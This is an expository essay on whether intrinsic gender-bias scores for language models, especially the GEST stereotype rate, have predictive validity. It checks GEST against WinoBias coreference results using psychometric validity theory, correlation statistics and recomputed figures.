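# Predictive validity of gender-bias scores: does a language-model score predict bias in coreference resolution?

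## Background: bias scores, the WinoBias test and the idea of predictive validity

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing and pick up its associations between gender and occupation, temperament or ability. Bias scores measure those associations. An intrinsic score measures bias directly in a language model or its word vectors, before anyone uses the model for a particular task. A downstream measure, which many papers call "extrinsic", measures bias in a system while it performs a task, such as sorting job applications. An intrinsic score has predictive validity to the extent that it predicts an outcome that matters in its own right. Researchers usually use a downstream measure as a proxy for that outcome.

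For gender bias, the usual task is coreference resolution, which means deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing, such as whom "she" refers to. The established test of bias in this task is WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in gender-stereotyped jobs. To test a new intrinsic score, researchers compute both that score and a WinoBias result for the same models and report how closely the two correlate. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.95 between its GEST score and a WinoBias score across eleven models, and concludes that GEST has predictive validity. The practice continues with *RPAM* (2026), which introduces another association metric and has "High Predictive Validity" in its title.

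### Why intrinsic scores need a check

Intrinsic scores are popular because they are easy to compute. A researcher can score a set of word vectors with a few word lists and some arithmetic. To measure the bias of a coreference system built on the same vectors, she has to train the system on text in which annotators have marked which expressions refer to the same person or thing, then run it on a test set. She has to repeat this for every set of vectors she wants to compare. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) did this for hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They complained that the field relied on metrics that are "easy to measure" rather than metrics that detect bias in applications. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used the most common intrinsic score, WEAT, or its extension to whole sentences.

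Intrinsic scores lose this advantage when a model is available only through a commercial interface, because they generally require the model's vectors or word probabilities. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), an audit of ten frontier models, excluded intrinsic benchmarks for this reason.

The larger problem is that a skewed intrinsic score does not show who is harmed, or how. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, imagine a system that filters CVs. If it picks a larger share of the qualified men than of the qualified women, qualified women lose interviews. But suppose male names lie closer to "career" and female names closer to "family" in a set of word vectors. We cannot tell from this what will happen to any applicant. A third of the papers that Orgad and Belinkov reviewed reported only intrinsic metrics.

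Work on debiasing (changing data, vectors or a model to reduce measured bias) assumes that lowering the intrinsic score will make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier research that had confirmed this. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its literature review that an intrinsic score can change while downstream behaviour does not. A correlation with WinoBias is appealing because it seems to link the score to harm in applications without anyone having to trace that harm.

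### Two kinds of intrinsic score

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and words from similar contexts get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a measure of similarity: it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, works on these cosines. It needs two sets of target words, $T_1$ and $T_2$, of equal size (say, stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs), and two sets of attribute words, $A_1$ and $A_2$ (male words and female words). Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, build the score from mean cosines. Write $c(t, A)$ for the mean cosine between a word $t$ and the words of a set $A$. Each target word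 gets the value

$$s(t) = c(t, A_1) - c(t, A_2),$$

and WEAT is the total of these values over the first target set minus their total over the second:

$$\text{WEAT} = \sum_{t \in T_1} s(t) - \sum_{t \in T_2} s(t).$$

A word's $s$ is its mean cosine similarity to the male words minus its mean cosine similarity to the female words. In an invented example, "physician" has a mean similarity of 0.40 to the male words and 0.30 to the female words, so its $s$ is 0.10. "Secretary" has means of 0.25 and 0.45, so its $s$ is −0.20. With one job in each target set, the WEAT score is 0.10 − (−0.20) = 0.30. Most papers instead report an effect size, which is the mean $s$ of the first target set minus the mean $s$ of the second, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the target words.

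Caliskan and her co-authors wanted to show that word vectors reproduce human associations that psychologists find with the Implicit Association Test. Their measure was an indicator that bias exists, but others later used it to predict how biased a system would be, a change that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute to "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

WEAT also fits newer models badly, because in these a word's vector changes with the sentence around it. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, applied WEAT to one such model, BERT, and found no significant bias on any of five tests. BERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. Kurita and colleagues therefore hid the pronoun in sentences like "___ is a programmer" and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to "he" and "she".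 This score showed significant bias on all five tests.

A raw comparison of the two pronouns has a flaw, because "he" may be the likelier word whatever the job. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, report that BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615 in "___ is a doctor", and from that figure alone one cannot tell how much is due to doctors. Kurita and colleagues correct for it by hiding the occupation as well and reading off the probabilities again. Write $p$ for a pronoun's probability with the occupation visible and $q$ for its probability with the occupation hidden. The score is then

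$$\log\frac{p_{\text{he}}}{q_{\text{he}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{she}}}{q_{\text{she}}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose "he" has probability 0.60 and "she" 0.20 when "programmer" is visible, and 0.40 and 0.20 when it is hidden. "He" is then three times as likely as "she" with the word visible, and twice as likely with it hidden. "Programmer" therefore multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

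Other probability scores work on whole sentences. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness measurement, distinguishes scores based on one hidden word from scores that hide the words of a sentence one at a time and add up their log probabilities. Researchers can use the second kind to test which of two sentences a model rates as more likely, a stereotyped one or a less stereotyped version of it.

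### The WinoBias sentences

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias from 40 occupations. They used US labour statistics to class 20 as male, because most of the workers were men, and 20 as female, because most were women. Women made up 2% of carpenters and 95% of secretaries, but some occupations were almost evenly split. Salespeople, classed as male, were 48% women, and editors, classed as female, were 52% women. The set has 3,160 sentences, half for development and half for testing. Each sentence contains two occupations and one pronoun, and appears once with a male pronoun and once with a female one.

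Type 1 sentences need knowledge of the world. A pair, as Katô and Miyao give it, is:

- "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients."
- The same sentence with "she" in place of "he".

Grammar allows the pronoun to refer to either person, but the person with too many clients would be the one hiring help, so the physician is the right answer in both versions. The version with "he" is pro-stereotypical because most physicians in the statistics are men, and the version with "she" is anti-stereotypical.

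In Type 2 sentences grammar settles the matter:

- "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient."
- The same sentence with "her" in place of "him".

The secretary does the telling, and if she were also the person being told, English would require "herself", so the pronoun must refer to the physician. Zhao and colleagues expected systems to do well on sentences like this.

The WinoBias gap is a system's performance on the pro-stereotypical sentences minus its performance on the anti-stereotypical ones. A hypothetical system that resolves 90% of the pro-stereotypical pronouns correctly and 70% of the anti-stereotypical ones has a gap of 20 points. Another that scores 52% and 50% has a gap of 2 points, but it does hardly better than chance. A system can have a small gap because it is fair or because it is inaccurate, so the gap means little without the two accuracies.

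Zhao and colleagues tested three coreference systems, one based on hand-written rules, one on a large set of linguistic features and one on a neural network. They scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's links that are right) and recall (the share of the right links that the system finds). The gaps ranged from 10.6 points, for the feature-based system on Type 1, to 39.2, for the rule-based system on Type 1. The paper's headline figure, an average gap of 21.1 points, is the mean of six gaps, from three systems on two types of sentence (recomputed from the published table, it is 21.15). It describes systems from 2018 and should not be used to estimate the gap in current ones. Even in 2018, retraining the neural system on gender-swapped text, with debiased word vectors, reduced its gap to 1.1 points on Type 1 and 2.1 on Type 2.

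To pass the test, a system must do equally well on both versions, for both types. Zhao and colleagues say that failing WinoBias can show that a system is biased, but warn in a footnote that passing may not show that it is unbiased.

### One set of sentences, three measures

Papers that report a "WinoBias score" can mean quite different things by it. The term originally referred to the performance gap of a trained coreference system. To measure this gap for a language model, according to Delobelle and colleagues, researchers usually fine-tune the model (train it further) on OntoNotes, a collection of texts with the coreferences marked, and then test it on the WinoBias sentences.

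A much quicker test skips the coreference system and hides the pronoun. In *Stereotype and Skew*, de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021) gave masked language models sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because ___ was overwhelmed with clients" and took whichever of "he" and "she" had the higher probability. The sentences are the same, but a coreference system has to find the person a given pronoun refers to, which has a right answer, whereas a masked model has to supply the pronoun, which has no right answer because a physician can be a man or a woman. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues treat the stereotypical pronoun as correct when they compute F1. They also separate "stereotype", the tendency to match pronouns to the expected jobs, from "skew", the tendency to use one gender everywhere. A single number would mix the two, even though a model that always fills in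 "he" has a large skew and no stereotype.

These pronoun guesses are relevant to coreference only if the model tracks which person the pronoun refers to. To test this, de Vassimon Manela and colleagues replaced the occupations with "Alice" and "Bob", so that each sentence had a correct pronoun. BERT reached an F1 of about 95 on Type 2 sentences but only about 60 on Type 1. XLM-RoBERTa-large scored only 21.7 for male pronouns on Type 2. When a model scores that low, its preference for "he" near "physician" may be just an association between the two words rather than a result of resolving the pronoun. The WinoBias figure in the GEST check is also a comparison of pronoun probabilities.

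The third use came with generative language models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it and which people mostly use by typing instructions. The researcher shows the model a WinoBias sentence and asks which of the two occupations the pronoun refers to. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) offers the two occupations and "UNKNOWN" as options and uses only sentences its authors regard as ambiguous, so naming either occupation is a sign of bias. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) use both types of sentence but compute accuracy only on Type 2, because they too regard Type 1 as ambiguous, although Zhao and colleagues, who wrote the sentences, thought Type 1 had right answers. For both types they also compute a selection bias, which is the absolute difference between how often the model picks an occupation when the pronoun is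 male and when it is female, averaged over all the occupations.

Their results for Llama 3 8B show that these measures can differ widely. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two occupation names, its accuracy on Type 2 was 94.4% for pro-stereotypical and 66.8% for anti-stereotypical sentences, a gap of 27.7 points (the gaps here are recomputed from the published accuracies). When they showed the model a few solved examples and then asked it directly, the accuracies were 99.6% and 94.1%, and the gap fell to 5.5 points. The selection bias on Type 1 sentences barely changed between the two methods, from 46.0% to 45.9%. Someone validating a new score against "WinoBias" could use either measure, even though only the Type 2 gap changed substantially with the method.

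Orgad and Belinkov divide bias metrics into three classes. *Extrinsic performance* metrics compare a model's output with correct answers to test whether gender affects how often the model is right. *Extrinsic prediction* metrics measure how gender changes the output when there is no correct answer to compare it with. *Intrinsic* metrics, such as WEAT, measure bias in the model's internal representations. WinoBias can be used for all three, since its sentences can also supply the contexts for WEAT-style tests on vectors.

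| What the researcher measures | What the model produces | Is there a right answer? | Class in Orgad and Belinkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of a trained coreference system | A link from pronoun to occupation | Yes | Extrinsic performance |
| Pronoun probabilities of a language model | "He" or "she" in a blank | No | Extrinsic prediction |
| Choice of a prompted model | The name of an occupation | On Type 2, yes; on Type 1, papers disagree | Performance or prediction, depending on the sentences |

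Researchers classify the middle row differently. Orgad and Belinkov count pronoun probabilities as extrinsic, but Delobelle and colleagues list the score of Kurita and colleagues, which rests on the same kind of probability, as intrinsic. If an intrinsic score is one that needs no task system, Delobelle and colleagues have the stronger case, because the score measures the model's word probabilities and nobody has trained the model to resolve coreference. Because usage is inconsistent, a paper can compare two measures of pronoun probabilities and describe the second as a downstream task.

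### What a correlation coefficient measures

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. It is calculated by multiplying each model's difference from the average intrinsic score by its difference from the average WinoBias result, averaging these products across models, and dividing by the product of the two standard deviations. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Because r does not depend on the scale of either measure, it can be 1 even if every model's WinoBias gap is tiny. It reflects the models' order and relative spacing but does not measure how biased any of them is.

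Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks. The lowest value becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and so on, so only the order counts. Suppose four invented models have intrinsic scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and WinoBias gaps of 5, 4, 6 and 20 points. Pearson's r is 0.98, because the fourth model is far above the others on both measures and largely determines the result. Spearman's coefficient is 0.80, because the first two models are in the wrong order and the size of the fourth model's lead no longer counts. Spearman's coefficient is usually written as ρ, but several papers in this field, including the one by Sivakumar and colleagues, also use ρ for Pearson's coefficient.

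An early validation shows why the coefficient should be read together with its p-value, the probability of a result at least that far from zero if the two quantities were unrelated. Kurita and colleagues compared their probability score with the behaviour of a pronoun-resolution system built on BERT. They scored the topics of Wikipedia passages for male bias and checked whether the system was more likely to link a female pronoun to nobody in the passage when the topics were more male-biased. They describe the two as "highly correlated", but Spearman's coefficient was 0.207, which is a weak relationship. The p-value was 4 in 100 billion, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it was that small largely because there were many passages.

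### Predictive, concurrent and convergent validity

The word "validity" comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the distinctions that later writers adapted. In the basic procedure, an investigator gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of what she wants to predict (the criterion), and computes the correlation. She is studying predictive validity if she obtains the criterion some time after the test, and concurrent validity if she obtains both at about the same time. The term "concurrent validity" also applies when one test is meant to replace another, such as a multiple-choice spelling test replacing dictation. With both kinds of validity, the investigator cares about the criterion. In their example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the block test may predict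 something he does care about.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapted these ideas for research on algorithmic fairness. They define predictive validity as the extent to which a measure predicts other relevant properties that are related to the thing measured but are not part of the measure itself. The order in time no longer matters, and the question is mainly whether the measure is useful. Convergent validity is the extent to which a measure correlates with other measures of the same thing whose validity has already been established. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a very high correlation also has a drawback, because a new measure that captures exactly what the old one did is probably unnecessary.

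Both pairs of authors worry about the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who counts dots in a patient's drawing as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks the count against a psychiatrist's rating. The psychiatrist gave a high rating partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than the dots. Agreement between the two measures shows that they pick up some common factor, and calling one of them the criterion adds nothing. Jacobs and Wallach give a higher-stakes example. Scores that predict reoffending from arrest records will tend to agree with other scores based on arrest records, and this agreement can give "a false sense of security" because arrests are a poor record of crimes.

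A researcher who computes an intrinsic score and a WinoBias result for the same finished models at about the same time is studying concurrent validity under Cronbach and Meehl's definitions. Under Jacobs and Wallach's definitions, the type of validity depends on which WinoBias result she uses. If she uses the performance gap of a trained coreference system, she is testing predictive validity, because the intrinsic score did not involve the coreference task. How much that gap matters in its own right is a separate dispute. If she instead derives both numbers from the models' pronoun probabilities, they share a method and perhaps a bias. A high correlation would then be closer to evidence of convergent validity, or might reflect only the shared method.

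## A worked case: the GEST score checked against WinoBias on eleven models

*Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* introduced GEST, a set of 3,565 English first-person sentences that each express one of 16 gender stereotypes. GEST was built because earlier tests either covered only the link between occupations and pronouns or put all stereotypes in one category, so nobody could tell which ones a model had learned.

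The check against WinoBias first appears in an appendix to the 2024 revision of *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*. The original version, from November 2023, lists weak correlation with downstream tasks among the known problems of bias measures but does not cite the WinoBias paper.

### From sentences to a stereotype rate

The team held a workshop with five gender experts, drew more than 100 stereotypes from the literature and grouped them into 16. Seven are about women (for example, that they are emotional, neat or beautiful) and nine about men (for example, that they are tough, rational or leaders). Five professional translators then wrote sentences for each one, such as "I like when my hair shines" for beauty and "I've never been afraid of anything" for toughness. Each sentence had to leave the speaker's gender open in English but reveal it when translated into Slovak. "I am emotional",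 for instance, becomes "Som emotívny" if the speaker is a man and "Som emotívna" if she is a woman. The Slovak requirement allowed the team to test translation systems with the same sentences.

The translators produced 4,002 sentences. An annotator guessed the stereotypical gender of each sentence before learning which stereotype it was supposed to express, and then judged whether the sentence fitted that stereotype. The team dropped 323 sentences at this stage and another 114 that were not in the first person singular.

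Because the English sentences have no gender, the team put them into templates that force a language model to choose one:

- ___ said: "I am emotional" (He or She)
- The ___ said: "I am emotional" (man or woman)
- "I am emotional", ___ said. (he or she)
- "I am emotional", the ___ said. (man or woman)

Write $t(s)$ for a sentence $s$ inside a template, $w_m$ for the male word and $w_f$ for the female word. The score of one sentence is the ratio

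$$\frac{P(w_m \mid t(s))}{P(w_f \mid t(s))}.$$

The masculine rate of a stereotype, $q_i$, is the geometric mean of the ratios for its sentences. To get the geometric mean of $n$ numbers, one multiplies them and takes the $n$th root. It suits ratios because a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 1/2 are equally strong preferences in opposite directions. Their geometric mean is 1, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25, which would wrongly suggest a leaning towards men. The team then takes the geometric mean of the nine male stereotypes' rates, $q_m$, and of the seven female stereotypes' rates, $q_f$. The stereotype rate is

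$$g_s = \frac{q_m}{q_f}.$$

For English masked language models, the paper's average rates are 1.14 for male stereotypes and 1.00 for female ones, a ratio of 1.14. So the odds of the male word against the female word are about 14% higher when the sentence fits a stereotype about men than when it fits one about women. A model without stereotypes would have a ratio of 1.

The division removes any general preference for male words. If a model doubled its odds on "he" in every sentence, both $q_m$ and $q_f$ would double and $g_s$ would stay the same. The team therefore warns against interpreting a single $q_i$ on its own. A value above 1 does not mean that the model prefers the masculine, and only comparisons between the rates are informative.

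### The comparison with WinoBias

For the check, the team used the Type 1 sentences from the test half of WinoBias. Their example is "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful", where "she" refers to the housekeeper. They compared the probabilities that a masked model gave to the male and the female pronoun in that position, again as a ratio. Then they took the geometric mean over the sentences in which the pronoun refers to a stereotypically male occupation, $\hat{q}_m$, and over those in which it refers to a stereotypically female one, $\hat{q}_f$. The WinoBias score is

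$$\hat{g}_s = \frac{\hat{q}_m}{\hat{q}_f}.$$

The comparison of GEST and WinoBias scores covers eleven masked models: ALBERT-base, BERT-base, multilingual BERT (mBERT), DistilBERT, RoBERTa-base, the base and large ELECTRA generators, XLM-RoBERTa in three sizes (base, large and XL), and XLM-V-base. Pearson's r between the two scores was 0.95 (p = 1.06 × 10⁻⁵). Several of the models are closely related, which weakens the evidence.

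The team had reason to expect a link because occupational stereotypes, they write, are often closely related to the ones in GEST. The WinoBias occupations "CEO", "manager" and "supervisor" match the stereotype that men are leaders, and "nurse", "secretary" and "counselor" match the stereotype that women are empathetic and caring. A model that has learned one kind of stereotype from its training text has probably learned the other.

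They conclude from the correlation that the GEST score has predictive validity for masked models, and that this validity carries over to the generative models and machine translation systems they tested. They also conclude that the rates for the 16 individual stereotypes must be valid, because those rates add up to a valid total.

### No coreference system took part

The team calls this predictive validity because WinoBias was designed for coreference systems, and coreference resolution is a downstream task for a language model. Both statements are true, but in this check the eleven models filled in a blank, as they had for GEST, and the team calls the two procedures "very similar". No model linked a pronoun to an occupation, and the team did not train a coreference system on top of any of the models. So the correlation is closer to evidence of convergent validity than of predictive validity.

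The WinoBias score arguably does measure some coreference. The example sentence names both a chief and a housekeeper, so a model that only associated each word with a gender would be pushed towards "he" by one and "she" by the other. To favour "she" when the housekeeper is meant and "he" when the chief is meant, the model needs some information about which of them the clause describes. A score well above 1 is therefore hard to reach from occupation words alone.

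But that information might come from the order of the two occupations rather than from resolving the pronoun. It might also come from the clause itself, if "was helpful" makes "she" more likely no matter who is meant. In that case, the WinoBias score would partly measure the same association between temperament and gender as GEST. In the "Alice" and "Bob" experiment, BERT, at least, often failed to track the person in Type 1 sentences, the only type the GEST check uses.

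Because the two scores share a method, they can correlate for reasons unrelated to gender. Language models differ in how much their probabilities shift when the context changes. Suppose two models have the same associations, but the second reacts twice as strongly, so the logarithm of every ratio doubles. If the first model has a GEST rate of 1.10 and a WinoBias score of 1.50, the second has 1.10² = 1.21 and 1.50² = 2.25. Across models that differed only in this respect, the logarithms of the two scores would correlate at exactly 1.

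On a fill-in-the-blank test, a model that reacts more strongly to stereotyped sentences is more stereotyped by definition. A claim of predictive validity also requires that the same model make more biased decisions once it has been trained to resolve coreference, which doesn't follow from its test result.

### Crossing traits with methods

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a "trait-method unit", meaning that its score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. They define reliability as agreement between measurements of the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between measurements of the same trait by methods that are as different as possible. Because methods can be more or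 less similar, reliability and validity lie on a continuum. Agreement between two ratios of pronoun probabilities is near the reliability end, even though the sentences differ.

Their remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and report all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should clearly correlate, and more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. A test can fail because it correlates too highly with a test it was meant to differ from.

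One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a study of schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. When classmates rated each other, the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Together, these figures make it likelier that children gave good ratings on everything to the classmates they thought well of than that courteous children are honest. Campbell and Fiske found that most publications reported only parts of such correlation tables, which tends to hide how much of a score comes from the method of measurement.

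The paper's 0.95 is one of six correlations that a full design for GEST would produce. That design would measure two contents (the GEST stereotypes and the WinoBias occupations) with two methods (pronoun probabilities and the error gap of a trained coreference system), giving four measures to correlate with each other. The most useful of the five missing correlations is between the GEST score, computed as in the paper, and the WinoBias gap of coreference systems built on the same eleven models. If it were near 0.95, shared method would no longer be a plausible explanation for the published agreement, but if it were near 0.3, most of that agreement would probably be due to the method.

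An easier check would apply the same method to a trait unrelated to gender. One could score the same models on how much more they favor "yellow" over "green" in sentences about bananas than in sentences about cucumbers. If that score also correlated at 0.9 with the WinoBias score, the models would differ mainly in how strongly they respond to context.

Even a full table can be hard to interpret. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent proposal to update the framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between trait and method as one problem with the statistical models that psychologists now fit to such data. The ambiguity is small for GEST, because the probability of a word filling a blank and a trained system's decision are plainly different things to measure.

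### The same sentences under two methods

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025), a later paper by the GEST paper's first author, comes close to this design, but for chat models. It ran 14 tests on 12 models from six companies. None of the tests measures coreference, so GenderBench does not repeat or extend the WinoBias check, but two apply different methods to the GEST sentences.

GenderBench's *Gest* is a multiple-choice test in which the model reads a sentence and chooses whether men, women or neither are more likely to say it. The stereotype rate is the share of stereotypical answers minus the share of anti-stereotypical ones. In GenderBench's *GestCreative*, the model writes a profile of a character in a novel whose motto is one of these sentences, and the test counts the pronouns in the profile. Two more tests use the same writing task, but *Inventories* starts from single traits such as "nurturing"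 and *JobsLum* from occupations.

Pikuliak does not report the correlations between these tests across models, so the values below are computed from his published scores, rounded to two decimals.

| Stereotype rates compared, across 12 chat models | Content | Method | r (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gest* and *GestCreative* | Same sentences | Different | −0.61 |
| *GestCreative* and *Inventories* | Different | Same | 0.85 |
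| *GestCreative* and *JobsLum* | Different | Same | 0.57 |
| *Gest* and *JobsLum* | Different | Different | −0.65 |

This is a bad result by Campbell and Fiske's standard. Two measures built on identical sentences rank the models differently on stereotyping, while measures that share only the writing task rank them similarly. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the highest stereotype rate of the twelve on the multiple-choice test (0.69) and the lowest on the character test (0.11).

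The negative sign is probably related to the "neither" option. A chat model that has learned to decline open questions about men and women gets a low score on the multiple-choice test, but it may still write a stereotyped character when it has to create one. A model that picks its answers at random scores zero, as a fair one does. GenderBench's documentation acknowledges problems with both tests. The multiple-choice questions may be too artificial for reliable results, and some of the sentences do not work as mottos.

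I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because twelve models are few and *Inventories* overlaps with GEST in content. The figures also come from chat models, whereas a masked model that must fill a blank with "he" or "she" has no neutral option, so the 0.95 could still be sound for masked models. But the table makes it hard to assume that a model's level of GEST stereotyping stays the same however one measures it, and the claim of predictive validity depends on something like that assumption.

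### What else supports the score

The correlation is still informative, because the GEST score would not order the models as WinoBias does if it were mostly noise or depended on quirks of its wording. Different people wrote the two sets of sentences years apart, in different forms and mostly about different things. GEST has a quotation about shiny hair, for example, while WinoBias has a chief tipping a housekeeper. There is some overlap, since GEST's examples for "men are leaders" include "I am the manager of this company" and one about becoming a CEO, and both jobs are in WinoBias. But a few sentences like these, out of 3,565, could hardly produce a correlation of 0.95. Someone who wants to rank masked models by how far stereotypes shift their pronoun probabilities could use either score, and GEST has the advantage of more varied content.

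The team also shows that the results are consistent. The masculine rates of the stereotypes correlate at 0.87 on average between templates and at 0.83 between models. Because these correlations are across stereotypes, they show that leadership comes out as more masculine than beauty in most templates and models, but not that the same *models* come out as the most stereotyped in each template. That depends on the stereotype rates for each template, which were also generally consistent according to the first version of *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, except for BERT and DistilBERT on the third template. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between four ways of attaching "he said" to a sentence is evidence of reliability.

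Two models have unusually low GEST scores for their size. Phi-1, a generative model, was trained only on text about programming, and mBERT was trained only on Wikipedia. Later Phi models, which had more general training data, score much higher. The team also takes the two low scores as validation of the method. This may be better evidence than a correlation because it links the score to a known cause, as a model trained on little text about people should have few stereotypes about them.

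mBERT is a less convincing case than Phi-1 because the team has explained its low score in two ways. In 2023, they suggested that mBERT might show little stereotyping on Slavic sentences because its command of language is generally weak. In the 2024 revision, they point to its training data instead. If the earlier explanation is right, mBERT scores low on GEST because it reacts weakly to everything, and it would score low on WinoBias for the same reason. The team also describes the link to training data as anecdotal. They looked for a cause after noticing the low scores, which is weaker evidence than predicting which models would score low.

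### From masked models to other systems

The paper also applies GEST to 22 generative models and four translation systems, but the correlation does not include them. A correlation among masked models can support the score for other systems only if the score works the same way for them.

The formula is the same for generative models, but the team can use only the last two templates, because a generative model predicts each word from only the text before it. For the same reason, they could not simply repeat the WinoBias check. In "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because ___ was helpful", the words that show who is meant come after the pronoun, so a generative model cannot use them to predict it. The check would instead have to compare the probabilities of the two complete sentences or prompt the model with a question. Either is feasible, but it would be a new validation with an unknown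 result.

Translation is further removed, since the score itself is different. The team translates each sentence into a Slavic language and records whether the speaker comes out as a man or a woman. Write $p_m$ for the average share of masculine translations for male stereotypes and $p_f$ for the share for female stereotypes. The stereotype rate is then a difference,

$$f_s = p_m - p_f.$$

The paper's averages are 0.86 and 0.70, which give a rate of 0.16 (recomputed). Unlike $g_s$, $f_s$ does not cancel out a general preference for the masculine. A system that translates every sentence in the masculine has $f_s = 0$, the same as a system without any bias. The team recognises this and advises comparing $f_s$ mainly between systems that use the masculine about equally often. Validating $g_s` therefore does not validate $f_s$. The team could have checked $f_s$ directly against WinoMT, which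 measures occupational stereotypes in translation and which they describe as an influential test.

The paper does show that different systems rank the stereotypes in similar ways. "Women are beautiful" is the most feminine of the 16 stereotypes in 31 of the 32 combinations of translation system and language, and it is among the most feminine for language models too. This is good evidence that the sentences carry the same associations for different kinds of system, but it is not evidence about whether the score ranks the systems themselves correctly.

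### From the total to its sixteen parts

The team's last inference is that the rates for individual stereotypes "must be valid" if their aggregate predicts well. This does not follow, because an average can predict well even when some of the rates in it are invalid. The problem matters because the main attraction of GEST over WinoBias is that it separates one stereotype from another.

On the first template, for example, the published masculine rates for XLM-V-base run from 0.74 (beautiful) to 0.96 (weak) for the seven female stereotypes, with a geometric mean of 0.89. For the nine male stereotypes they run from 0.82 (sexual) to 1.20 (leaders), with a geometric mean of 1.04. The stereotype rate is 1.04 / 0.89, or about 1.17. "Men are sexual" has a lower masculine rate than the average stereotype about women, so on this template the model treats it as a feminine topic. Dropping that one stereotype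 of the sixteen would raise the stereotype rate only slightly, to 1.20. The means and the stereotype rates derived from them are recomputed.

"Men are sexual" falls on the feminine side for the translation systems and for most of the language models. The team suggests that the models have instead picked up the sexualisation of women. That may well be right, and if so, the rate does not measure the stereotype in its name.

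Another of the team's analyses raises a broader doubt, because the models seem to have reacted to the topic of family rather than to what the sentences said about the speaker. The team took 166 sentences that express male stereotypes but contain a word such as "child", "kids" or "partner". For English masked models, the masculine rate of these sentences was 0.98, about the same as for female stereotypes (1.00) and well below male stereotypes in general (1.14). The team concludes that this does not disprove their results. I agree for the overall score, since the 166 sentences are less than a tenth of the male-stereotype sentences. But the effect could matter a lot for a single stereotype if many of its sentences mention family, as those for "men are providers" might.

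The team's reasons for expecting a correlation also suggest a way to test the score's individual stereotype rates. If the rate for "men are leaders" measures that stereotype, it should predict a model's pronouns for managers and supervisors better than its pronouns for carpenters. Similarly, the rate for "women are empathetic and caring" should predict pronouns for nurses and counselors better than pronouns for hairdressers, for example. WinoBias already contains the sentences needed for this test, and the eleven models are public.

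## What a correlation across a small set of models can show

The correlation of 0.95 between the GEST and WinoBias scores is based on eleven data points, one for each masked language model. Adding to GEST's 3,565 sentences would make each model's score more precise but would not add data points. How much the correlation shows about other models therefore depends on how many models the team tested, how closely those models are related and how widely they differ.

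### The margin of error

The usual margin of error for a correlation comes from a transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher. It is needed because r cannot exceed 1, so an estimate near the top of the scale has more room to be wrong on one side than on the other. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

On the new scale the error is roughly normal, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models. For r = 0.95, z is half the natural logarithm of 39, or 1.83. With eleven models the standard error is $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354, so the 95% interval for z is 1.83 ± 1.96 × 0.354, or 1.14 to 2.52. Converted back to correlations, the interval is 0.81 to 0.99.

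The two ends are further apart when measured by r², the share of the variance in one score that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. It is about 66% at the lower end and 97% at the upper. Even the lower end, 0.81, is a strong correlation. If the eleven models were independent draws from a larger population of masked models, the check would be good evidence that the two scores are correlated in that population.

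In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) correlated pairs of benchmarks across many subsets of models to see how much the results depend on the choice of models. With small subsets, the standard deviation of the correlation approached 0.25. For one pair of chatbot benchmarks, the coefficient ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. They recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, drawn at random and covering different sizes, architectures and training methods. The GEST check just meets the minimum, but its models are well-known ones rather than a random sample.

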